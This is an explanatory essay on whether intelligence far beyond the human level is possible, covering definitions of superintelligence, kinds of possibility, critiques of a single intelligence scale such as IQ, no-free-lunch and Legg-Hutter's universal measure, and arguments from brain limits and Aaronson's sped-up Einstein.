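# Whether intelligence far beyond the human level is possible, and what the claim would need to establish

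## What does it mean to say that intelligence could go far beyond the human level?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually every intellectual domain, from proving theorems to running a company. The British statistician I. J. Good stated the idea in its classic form in 1965, and much of the writing on the promise and danger of artificial intelligence (AI) now assumes that such minds could exist. People debating this assumption often misunderstand one another because "superintelligence is possible" and "superintelligence is coming" are different claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the other.

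Pereira takes his definition of superintelligence from the philosopher David Chalmers, but the two make different claims about it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, judged it unlikely that human thought runs anywhere near the limits of what is physically possible. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that we will probably never create superintelligence. He argues that you should reason as if your present moment of experience were a random draw from all the conscious experience there ever is, with larger minds counting for more. If superintelligent machines ever existed in large numbers, nearly all experience would be theirs, and a random draw would almost certainly land on one of them. Since you are human, he infers that such machines probably never come to dominate, which lowers the odds that anyone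 creates even one.

Many readers will object to treating themselves as a random draw, and Pereira's argument works only if the machines would be conscious. Even if it is sound, it has no bearing on what the laws of nature allow. Pereira admits this. He identifies no particular obstacle and mentions that humanity might destroy itself first. His conclusion that such machines are unlikely to arise is therefore compatible with Chalmers's claim that there is room for intelligence above the human level.

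They do disagree elsewhere, since Chalmers also argues that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. Another philosopher, Luciano Floridi, is the sharpest opponent of that claim discussed here. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (2015), Floridi granted that a superintelligence could develop but called this "a mere logical possibility", like the possibility that an unknown relative has just left you ten million dollars. He judged "true AI" to be "utterly implausible", largely because nobody had any idea how to begin engineering it. He wrote that before the current generation of AI systems, and a reader today may weigh the engineering point differently, but his distinction between what could happen and what anyone should expect still holds.

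### Definitions

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) used the term "ultraintelligent machine" for one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would have to outperform even the cleverest individual by a wide margin in every intellectual activity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made that word the standard term, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The qualifier "virtually" is sensible because some tasks leave no room for better performance. For example, two competent players of noughts and crosses always draw, so no mind can surpass a careful child at the game.

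Neither man put a size on "far" or "greatly". Chalmers did, after a fashion. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Write I(x) for the intelligence of x, h for the most intelligent human and m for the mouse. A system s then counts as AI++ when

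I(s) − I(h) ≥ I(h) − I(m).

The standard of being as far beyond the best human as the best human is beyond a mouse is less definite than it looks. Suppose the mouse scores 1 and the best human 100. An equal difference in scores would put the threshold at 199, just under twice the human score, while an equal ratio would put it at 10,000. Chalmers assumes for simplicity that some measure assigns a value to every system, and acknowledges that a critic might deny this. Pereira, who also needs such a scale, says only that a rigorous one "should be achievable".

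Chalmers also stipulates that intelligence means behaviour, including the outputs a system would produce as well as those it does produce, regardless of what goes on inside it. Floridi distinguishes doing things better from thinking better, and accepts that digital devices outperform us at more and more tasks while being "no cleverer than a toaster". A machine that was better than every lawyer at arguing and every mathematician at proving theorems would count as superintelligent under Chalmers's stipulation, but Floridi could still deny that it was intelligent at all. Some of the disagreement between believers and sceptics is therefore about the word "intelligence". The definitions used here follow Chalmers and concern performance.

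### Three ways of being super

Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, sets out with page references.

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would finish four years of doctoral research in about a day and a half. The outside world would seem to it to have nearly stopped. The guide mentions that being very small or living in a virtual environment would partly remedy this.

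A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on tasks that can be divided into parts, and it improves when it gains members or becomes better organised. Companies, governments and academic fields are already collective intelligences, so a collective superintelligence must be more capable than they are. Leo and Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry, *Collective superintelligence*, therefore requires that the whole system vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains.

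A *quality superintelligence* thinks better than humans, so it can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, just as humans can do tasks that other animals cannot. It need not be faster or more skilled at the things we already do well. This form is the hardest to picture because nobody can give a worked example of a thought no human could have.

The forms are good at different tasks. In the guide's example of finding a fact on the internet, one person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. Bostrom calls the tasks that a form handles well as it stands its "direct reach". He thought that each form could in time create the others, so that their "indirect reach" is the same, but someone could accept the three definitions and still reject this further claim about what such minds would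 build.

Chalmers and Bostrom disagree about whether speed counts toward intelligence. Chalmers treats the two as independent, so a mind that merely runs faster is not more intelligent. An ordinary human mind sped up a millionfold would therefore be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense but would not even reach AI+ in Chalmers's. Anyone who says that superintelligence is obviously possible because computers are fast has shown, at most, that it is possible in Bostrom's sense.

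### Five claims

With the definitions in hand, the thesis that intelligence could go far beyond the human level breaks up into claims of rising strength.

1. Machines exceed humans at some intellectual tasks.
2. A machine could exceed humans at virtually all of them.
3. A machine could exceed humans at virtually all of them by a very wide margin.
4. Some real development process could produce such a machine with resources that people can obtain.
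5. Someone probably will produce one.

The third is the "way beyond" claim. Each claim presupposes the ones before it but doesn't follow from them automatically. Each therefore requires more to be shown than the last, and someone who asserts the fifth has to defend all five.

The first claim has been true for decades, but it does not imply the second. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) observes that a single-purpose program built for either chess or algebra cannot do the other. Machines could therefore beat humans at any number of individual tasks without any single machine beating them at every task.

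A machine could surpass the best human in every field by only a small margin, just as a decathlete could win each of the ten events by a centimetre or a hundredth of a second. Such a machine would be AI+ but nowhere near AI++, which is why Chalmers gives the step from AI+ to AI++ its own premise.

The third claim is about whether such a mind can exist, and the fourth is about whether anyone could make one. Physicists discuss a hypothetical object called a Boltzmann brain, which Pereira also describes. Given an immense amount of time, particles moving at random would occasionally form a working brain, complete with thoughts and memories. If one such accident produced a mind as far above ours as ours is above a mouse's, the "way beyond" claim would be true, but engineers would have learned nothing about how to build one.

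Finally, even if superintelligence is possible, people's choices or circumstances might keep it from being built. In October 2025, hundreds of public figures signed a statement calling for a ban on its development. If governments adopted and enforced such a ban, superintelligence might never appear.

### Kinds of possibility

Much of the confusion sits in the word "could", which covers at least three things.

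Something is *logically possible* if its description contains no contradiction, which is a very weak requirement. Floridi contrasts "I could be sick tomorrow", spoken by someone who already feels unwell, with "I could be a butterfly that dreams to be a human being". Both are logically possible, but only the first is worth planning for.

Something is *physically possible* if the laws of nature permit it, whether or not anyone could make it. Travel faster than light involves no contradiction, but the laws of nature don't permit it. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) believes that no machine, however intelligent, could break the laws of physics or compute something that no Turing machine can compute. (A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, which can carry out any step-by-step procedure.) The standard example of such a computation is determining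 without fail, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. One can describe without contradiction a device that always gives the right answer. Fox thinks no such device could exist because, as far as anyone knows, a Turing machine can simulate every physical process, including quantum ones, even if only very slowly. He calls this a well-supported thesis, not a theorem.

*Technical feasibility* is narrower still, because it depends on the technology available at the time. By 1800, birds had long since shown that heavier-than-air flight was physically possible, but no workshop could have built an aeroplane.

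Disputes can shift from one kind of claim to another without either side saying so. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning a single machine as capable as a human in every area, is impossible. They argue that engineers would have to emulate the human brain in software, but the brain is a complex system, and mathematics cannot model complex systems well enough to predict them. If human-level machines are impossible, then superhuman ones are too. Rapaport replied that they had shown this to be practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, but not logically impossible. He points to their statement that complex systems escape "any known type of mathematical model" and notes that an unknown type might succeed. If Rapaport has read them correctly, their argument bears on the fourth claim as things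 stand today and leaves the second and third open, although they intend a much stronger conclusion.

*Likelihood* differs from all of these because it comes in degrees, whereas a thing is either possible or not in a given sense. A claim about likelihood also means little without a stated period or conditions. According to Chalmers, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The forecast was wrong, but its failure has no bearing on whether such a machine is physically possible. Chalmers was more cautious, predicting superintelligence within centuries "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of inclination, or deliberate prevention. (More generally, a defeater is any fact or event that blocks an argument's conclusion even though its other premises hold.) Two people can agree completely about what is possible even if one puts the odds of superintelligence this century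 at one in a thousand and the other at nine in ten.

### Beyond which humans?

One term in the five claims, "humans", is still imprecise. Good compared machines with the cleverest individual. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes the thesis he criticises as one about machines "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote of systems whose capabilities far surpass "those of biological humanity as a whole". A machine could meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

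A machine could be far more intelligent than any individual human and still be less capable than humanity as a whole. For example, if the best single human could solve ten of a hundred unsolved problems from across the sciences in a year, a machine that solved forty would outperform every individual by at least a factor of four. But the world's specialists, who have different strengths and work in parallel with their laboratories, libraries and software, might solve seventy between them in the same year.

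The result also depends on how much time is allowed. Large organisations are slow compared with the people in them. The guide to Bostrom's book gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop. The company responds only as fast as the one employee who reacts, and any intelligence the company as a whole contributes went into procedures it wrote months or years earlier. If the time limit for the hundred problems were an afternoon instead of a year, the specialists would barely have time to contact each other, and the machine might win comfortably.

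It is also unclear what to count on each side of the comparison. Humanity's tools include computers, but they have to exclude the machine being tested. Otherwise, humanity could always do at least as well as the machine by asking it, and no machine could ever exceed us. On the machine's side, software is easy to copy. A machine that performs worse than the world's specialists might outperform them when run as ten thousand coordinated copies. Whether that would be a single superintelligence or a collective one depends on whether the copies count as one mind or a population.

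## Is intelligence something a machine could have vastly more of?

Calling a machine far more intelligent than any human assumes that intelligence comes in amounts, as height and weight do. Chalmers needs this assumption when he compares the gap between a machine and the best human with the gap between that human and a mouse. Several critics reject it. They accept that a machine can be better than us at chess or arithmetic, but they think "more intelligent" describes nothing unless a task is specified. If they are right, the "way beyond" claim as people usually state it has too little content to be true or false.

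### Pinker's superpowers

In July 2022, in an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog titled *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that an intelligent system is a collection of mechanisms, such as search, pattern-matching and the error correction by which neural networks learn. A mechanism that works well on one problem may be useless on another. Researchers can study what each one does, but he thinks they learn nothing by combining them all into a single variable called "intelligence" and then imagining far more of it.

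He compares "superintelligence" with "superpower". Anyone can define a superpower as flight, X-ray vision, super-speed and the rest of Superman's abilities, and would recognise a man who had them, but that doesn't mean some advanced physiology produces them all together. Nor does the fact that steroids make athletes stronger and faster mean that enough steroids would produce a Superman. We have machines that fly and machines that detect X-rays, but each uses its own technology.

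Pinker had said that superintelligence was not "coherent in the sense of being physically realizable". Aaronson replied that this combined two separate objections. For Aaronson, a concept is coherent if we could recognise an instance of it, whether or not nature permits one. A perpetual motion machine is coherent in this sense but presumably impossible. His test for superintelligence is whether a system is as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight as von Neumann was beyond an average person. If Pinker agrees that we would recognise such a system, the remaining dispute is about physics and engineering.

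Pinker thought this test was too easy to pass, since someone could equally claim to be able to recognise a square circle. He said the word "corresponds to no single actual phenomenon in the world". Aaronson answered that the same was true of the computer in the nineteenth century. A sceptic then could have asked why anyone would expect one device to play music, keep a calendar, order food and do difficult calculations. That list looks as miscellaneous as Superman's powers, yet one kind of machine now does everything on it. The example shows that a single thing can have abilities that look unrelated. It can't show that superintelligence will become real as the computer did, and Aaronson claimed only that he saw no reason of physics or logic against it.

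Pinker also cites the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which people predicted in the 1960s. He grants that it is physically possible but says it would be very hard to build and of doubtful benefit. The example is a fair warning about forecasts, but it bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligence, and it assumes we know what one would be.

### What IQ and g can measure

Psychologists do have a number for intelligence, and Pinker himself defends it. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, called g, accounts for a large share of the differences between people on nearly every intelligence test. It also correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the cortex. In a question that Aaronson relayed to Pinker, Sarah Constantin asked why g could not measure something that would still make sense well beyond the highest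 level seen in humans.

Pinker answered that g describes differences among humans, within the narrow range that humans occupy. The way statisticians compute it shows why this matters. Suppose people take n tests, and let x₁ to xₙ be one person's scores, each expressed as a distance from the group's average. Then

g = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ,

where the weights a₁ to aₙ are the ones (for a fixed overall size) that make the sum vary as much as possible across the people tested. The weights therefore depend on how the scores happen to correlate in that group. Any set of correlated scores yields such a factor. Better swimmers also tend to be better fencers and shooters, so an overall pentathlon score makes sense, but it tells you nothing about how bodies work.

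The abilities that IQ tests measure are correlated in people, but they need not be in machines. Pinker notes that by the 1970s a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any human, yet the same code was no use for anything else. Extremely high scores on parts of an IQ test therefore don't amount to superintelligence.

Pinker has the stronger argument about g itself, since its weights are fitted to humans and need not apply to machines. But part of Constantin's idea is still plausible. Pinker suggests that g probably reflects some overall fitness of the nervous system, and a brain with more of that fitness might be better than any so far. This is a hypothesis about brains, though, and g has no unit for measuring how much better such a brain would be.

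Another limitation of IQ is that it ranks people. It began as a ratio, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 12/10 × 100 = 120. Psychologists have since discarded mental age (Legg and Hutter, 2007, *Universal Intelligence*). They now fit scores to a bell curve with an average of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 therefore means that someone scored two standard deviations above average, or better than about 98% of people, not that they have 30% more of anything. Psychologists could just as well have set the average at 0, and then someone "ten times as intelligent" as the average person would also score 0, because ten times 0 is 0.

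IQ scores are based on rank among people, so the scale stops being meaningful once there is no one left to rank. With roughly eight billion humans alive, the top rank is one in eight billion, which on the bell curve is about 6.3 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 1,000 would be sixty standard deviations above average, a rank that would require a far larger population than has ever existed. Temperatures in Celsius have a similar problem with ratios, since 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Physicists solved it by finding an absolute zero and measuring from there, but nobody has done this for intelligence.

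### One dimension or many

The problem may lie in the concept of intelligence as well as the choice of test. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. He challenges the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. No scientific evidence supports any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly expects artificial minds to be "extra-human", meaning outside our experience but not above us.

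He also argues from engineering that every design involves trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a machine built for that thing alone. After two centuries of industry, different machines move faster, lift more and cut better than we do, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task that person does.

The trade-off is real, but a general machine could lose to specialised machines at every speciality and still be superintelligent, because it would only have to beat humans. An ordinary laptop is a compromise between many uses and still does arithmetic better than any accountant. Kelly is also less sceptical than his slogan suggests. He compares minds task by task when he writes that squirrels exceed humans at one type of cognition. His forecast that "no one entity will do all we do better" makes sense only if such comparisons are meaningful,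 and a machine could one day prove it wrong.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue more carefully against a single scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define general intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. This capacity varies by degree along an enormous number of dimensions. To reduce it to one number, someone would have to list the kinds of task, decide how much each counts, score the system on all of them and combine the results. If one model for doing this gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different figure. Using human abilities as the standard doesn't help, because humans are poor at many things too. We can't detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

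By "strange intelligence" they mean a pattern of strengths and weaknesses unlike the human one, and they expect AI to have it. The idea challenges both enthusiasts and sceptics. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but this doesn't mean they have the other abilities that tend to accompany a high score in people. Mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle doesn't show that an image classifier is stupid, any more than optical illusions show that people are.

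Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that systems which far exceed us in some respects and trail us in others are much more likely than a general superintelligence. They reason that as long as our architecture differs from a machine's, we will probably keep some advantages. This step is weaker than the rest. If humans score 1 on each of four tasks and a machine scores 2, 50, 7 and 300, the machine's profile is very strange, but it is still ahead on all four. A difference in architecture is a reason to expect peaks and dips, but it doesn't settle whether any dip falls below the human level.

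The number of tasks matters. Suppose a machine has a 99% chance of beating the best human at any given task, independently of the others. Its chance of winning all of 100 tasks is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance of winning all of 500 is under 1%. But its chance of winning at least 95 out of 100 is above 99.9%. Real abilities come in clusters, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show how much the word "virtually" matters in the definition of superintelligence. Finding a few tasks at which humans remain ahead does not refute the claim that a machine could surpass us at virtually all tasks.

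### The no-free-lunch theorem

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, writes that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that we know this from a mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorem. He considers an octopus's intelligence specialised in being an octopus, and a human's in being human. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes his essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

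The theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, concerns searching for good solutions. Take a finite set of candidate solutions and a finite set of possible scores. A "problem" is any function f that assigns a score to every candidate. An algorithm examines m different candidates, never the same one twice, and d is the list of scores it finds. Then for any two algorithms a and b, and any list d,

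Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where P is the probability of getting that list and the sum runs over every possible function f. In words, if all possible problems count equally, then every search method does exactly as well on average as every other, including random search. One method can still beat another on a great many problems, provided that it loses on the rest.

Prediction works the same way. Suppose someone flips a coin three times, and you see the first two results and guess the third. There are eight possible sequences. If you always guess that the second result will repeat, you are right on HHH, THH, HTT and TTT. If you always guess that it will change, you are right on the other four. Any other rule also gets four out of eight. The rules tie because every sequence counts equally. If only HHH and TTT ever occurred, the first rule would always be right and the second always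 wrong.

MIRI points out that under equal weighting, where every long sequence is equally likely, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row is as likely to land tails next as heads, and nobody could learn anything from experience. Our world has regularities, such as the charge of an electron, which is the same today as it was yesterday. Chollet's theorem is true, but it averages over a collection of problems that is almost entirely noise, and an intelligent system never has to face that collection.

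In a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others. MIRI gives a series of examples, again with coins. One rule always assigns heads a probability of 0.73. It is unbeatable if the coin really has that bias, and poor otherwise. A more general method is Laplace's rule of succession, which after M heads and N tails gives the next flip a probability of heads equal to

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

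After four heads and no tails, for example, it gives 5/6. Within a couple of hundred flips it does about as well as the fixed rule on the coin that rule fits, and it can also learn a bias of 0.07. But if the flips kept repeating a pattern like HTTHTTHTT, it would only settle on a one-third chance of heads, whereas a person would soon see the pattern and predict each flip. Solomonoff induction is an even more general, idealised method that considers every pattern a computer program could generate and favours those with shorter programs, but no actual computer could run it.

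This answers the claim that generality is an illusion, but it doesn't establish a full scale. MIRI calls the ordering informal and asserts it only for "large enough milestones". If two predictors each spotted patterns the other missed, neither would obviously rank higher.

Chollet suspects that a human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive for more than a few days. MIRI replies that the part of the brain that controls movement may well be that specialised, but that people at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learn to fly aeroplanes. Humans have also walked on the Moon, which octopuses can't do, but that took many people working together with their tools, so it is better evidence about humanity than about any single brain. MIRI suggests that Chollet can call such gaps in ability whatever he likes if he doesn't want to describe them as gaps in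 intelligence.

### A single number for any agent

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted an absolute measure that would apply to any machine, without reference to how humans perform. Legg and Hutter started from much the same idea that Chilson and Schwitzgebel later adopted, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but they turned it into one number:

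Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols mean the following.

- π is the agent, a rule that takes the history so far (everything observed, done and received) and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, where a reward is a number from 0 to 1.
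- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, averaged over chance.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on some chosen universal computer, which they call the reference machine.
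- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one millionth.
- Υ(π), with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

In one of their example environments, an agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which succeeds half the time. With biased coins, an agent that learns from the results would eventually do better than one that doesn't. The preference for short programs is a form of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence.

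The resulting order is sensible for simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, because it gets almost no reward outside chess. A learner that only records which actions have led to reward ranks above Deep Blue, and one that also considers the previous step ranks higher. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

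Much in the formula is a matter of choice. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats it as one member of a family in which any set of non-negative weights gives a measure of intelligence. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that performance on those of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determines the score. A machine could therefore overtake us in every environment above 100 bits and its score would barely change. This is less absurd than it sounds, because short programs can pose hard problems, but the score still depends on a decision to favour environments with short programs.

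The choice of reference machine matters too, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If an environment takes 50 more bits to describe in one language than in another, its weight is about a thousand trillion times smaller in the first. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could change the ranking, but they expected little effect when the machines were simple and the agents highly intelligent.

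Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be, using a slightly different version of the measure. In one possible environment, the agent's first action determines whether it receives the maximum reward forever or nothing forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent that happens to start with the rewarded action then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, however clever it is. More generally, for any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine places it as close to the top as you like.

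Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". They regard the machines used in their proofs as unnatural, and a defender of the measure can fairly object that nobody would choose such machines. But nobody has found a definition of "natural" that identifies the right machine.

Even a perfect choice of weights would not give "ten times as intelligent" a clear meaning. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers replacing a score I that runs from 0 to 1 with 1/(1 − I), which keeps the agents in the same order. But scores of 0.9 and 0.99, which differ by 10%, become 10 and 100. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, at least for chess, though he adds that a tiny edge on it might decide a contest between very advanced agents. Rescaling can also turn a graph of exponentially rising intelligence into a straight line, if you plot the logarithm of the score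 instead.

### Three agents and four tasks

Some comparisons don't depend on any of these choices. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each attempt a hundred problems in four fields and get the following numbers right.

| Agent | Proofs | Diagnoses | Translations | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 90 | 95 | 70 |
| C | 98 | 30 | 40 | 35 |

B beats A in every field. C beats both at proofs and loses to both in every other field. To turn each row into a single score, someone has to decide how much weight to give proofs. Here are the totals for three such weights, with the remaining weight divided equally among the other fields.

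| Weight on proofs | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.0 | 84.5 | 41.3 | B, A, C |
| 25% | 42.5 | 83.8 | 50.8 | B, C, A |
| 80% | 26.0 | 81.0 | 85.4 | C, B, A |

Depending on the weights, C can come last, second or first. Asking whether C is really more intelligent than A is like asking for the system's true score under Model X or Model Y. But B stays ahead of A whatever the weights, because the difference between their totals is the sum of each weight times B's lead in that field, and every lead is positive. B also stays ahead if the fields are rescaled, as Hutter rescaled his scores, because rescaling never changes who is ahead in a field.

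This relation is called dominance. One agent dominates another on a set of tasks if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Dominance leaves many pairs unranked, such as B and C, but where it holds, we can rank two agents without a single scale.

It does depend on the set of tasks. Leike and Hutter also proved that if the set includes every environment a computer could simulate, no agent dominates any other. For any agent and rival, there is an environment that, at the first point where the two would act differently, gives full reward forever for the agent's choice and nothing for the rival's. Similarly, a person could outscore a superintelligence on a quiz that rewards whatever answer that person would give, right or wrong. So no agent could outperform us on every conceivable task. This is a reason to specify which tasks count, as Bostrom does when he limits his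 definition to domains "of interest".

The "way beyond" claim therefore doesn't need a scale of intelligence, provided that whoever makes it specifies a set of tasks and a group of humans for comparison. A machine is far beyond those humans if it outperforms them on virtually every task in the set, and on most of them by a large margin on the task's own measure, such as the hours needed to find a proof, the share of diagnoses that are wrong, or the years a team of specialists would need to catch up. Many of these quantities have a true zero, so "ten times" makes sense for them even though it doesn't for intelligence as a whole.

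Stated this way, the claim has a definite meaning. Pinker, Kelly, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel can dispute it only by arguing that no single system will have so many strengths at once. People can still disagree about which tasks belong in the set, but they no longer have to agree on how much each one counts.

Chalmers's definition of AI++ fails as written because it compares differences in intelligence, which can't be calculated without a scale, but the idea behind it survives. No amount of training would teach a mouse algebra, and a machine that could do things no amount of training would teach us would be a quality superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. This claim is about particular tasks, so it doesn't require a measure of intelligence.

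## Do human brains show that greater intelligence is possible?

The most common argument that minds could surpass ours starts from the human brain, since there is no known superintelligence to point to. It uses the brain as an existence proof, meaning an argument that something is possible because an example of it exists. The brain proves that matter can think as well as a human does, but showing that anything could think better requires further premises.

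### The argument in steps

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives a short version of the argument, and AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) gives a longer one. The version below combines the two and makes one assumption explicit.

1. The brain is a physical system, and its activity produces human intelligence.
2. A computer could do whatever the brain does that matters for intelligence.
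3. Evolution built the brain under tight limits on energy, skull size, signal speed and the reliability of its parts.
4. Machines don't face those limits, or face much looser ones.
5. Therefore, a machine could be more intelligent than any human.

The first two premises support only a machine that equals us, and AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that even this is difficult to establish because no single brain can do everything that humans can do. Each brain may have room for only one career's worth of knowledge, in which case a machine that could do every job would have to be much larger and more expensive than a brain. AI Impacts therefore uses the whole human population as its example. Together, people do every job as well as the best person at it, and each job requires only one person's labour. If a computer could do what one brain does, enough computers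 could do what the whole population does.

The case for greater-than-human intelligence rests on the brain's limits. Carlsmith writes that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit", even when people work in groups with the help of technology, because the groups still depend on brains. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, joined by 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion connections called synapses, and runs on about 20 watts. Carlsmith takes most of his comparison of brains with machines from Bostrom.

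| | Brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Signals per second from one part | a few hundred at most | about 2 billion |
| Speed of signals | some hundreds of metres per second at most | 300 million metres per second, using light |
| Size | must fit in a skull | can fill a warehouse |
| Wear | tires in hours, declines over decades | need do neither |
| Copying | nobody can copy one | easy |

The limits on signal speed and size affect one another. At 100 metres per second, a signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine that sent signals at light speed could be that wide without signals taking longer to cross it than they take to cross a brain.

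MIRI's *The Problem* adds that anatomy limited how large human brains could grow, because babies with bigger heads need a wider birth canal, which makes it harder to walk upright. By contrast, connecting ten times as many chips is sometimes enough to give an AI ten times as much computing power. MIRI also points out that evolution did not shape our brains for science, which is one reason we are so poor at mental arithmetic.

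A machine whose parts are ten million times faster than neurons would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person. A processor does very little in one tick of its clock, whereas a neuron that fires sends a signal through thousands of synapses. If every synapse carries a hundred signals a second, which is generous, and simulating each signal takes one operation, which is probably too few, then one second of brain activity takes between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ operations. A single processor that did one operation per tick, two billion times a second, would need between two months and a year and a half to simulate that second. To think faster than a person, the machine would need a vast number of processors working at once.

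Adding hardware to a mind would not necessarily make it think better. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) discusses working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, people's mental simulations of events can handle only about three causes and six steps. One economist predicted how Poland would fare after socialism from just inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. He did fairly well, though unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government closed fewer unproductive factories than it had promised. Computer models can include tens of thousands of variables, so it seems possible to improve on human simulations. But Sotala warns that adding memory chips to a computer simulating a brain would not give the simulated person more working memory.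 The limit may come from how the brain sorts relevant information from irrelevant, in which case overcoming it would require a different design.

Even so, the argument gives good reason to think that something more intelligent than us is possible. It would be a remarkable coincidence if an organ that runs on 20 watts and has to fit through a pelvis at birth had reached the best performance achievable at virtually every intellectual task. But the argument doesn't show how much more intelligent something could be. AI Impacts counts a set of AI systems as superhuman if they match humans at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them at some. Meeting that standard would fall well short of the "way beyond" claim, which requires a large margin on most tasks.

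### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

One thought experiment tries to reach a large margin without assuming any improvement in design. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, but offered an example he thought almost anyone would accept: a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. (Einstein took about ten years between the two, and a thousandth of that is just under four days.) After a year, it would have done a thousand years of thinking at Einstein's peak.

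The machine could work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Nobody has a detailed enough record of that brain, but Aaronson considers this irrelevant to whether such a machine could exist. He then adds sped-up versions of von Neumann, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker, working with thousands of copies of themselves. He thinks they would quickly become the main intellectual force on Earth. He doesn't expect anyone to build AI this way, but he chose the example because it assumes little more than that a computer could do what a brain does. That would make superintelligence a question for engineers instead of philosophers.

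The first of Pinker's three replies was that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein was wrong about quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he declared that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Speeding up his thinking would produce the same advice sooner. This is a fair objection to calling one sped-up physicist a superintelligence, since the definition requires superiority in virtually every domain. It is much weaker against a large group of sped-up experts from every field, although they would still share any weakness that all humans have.

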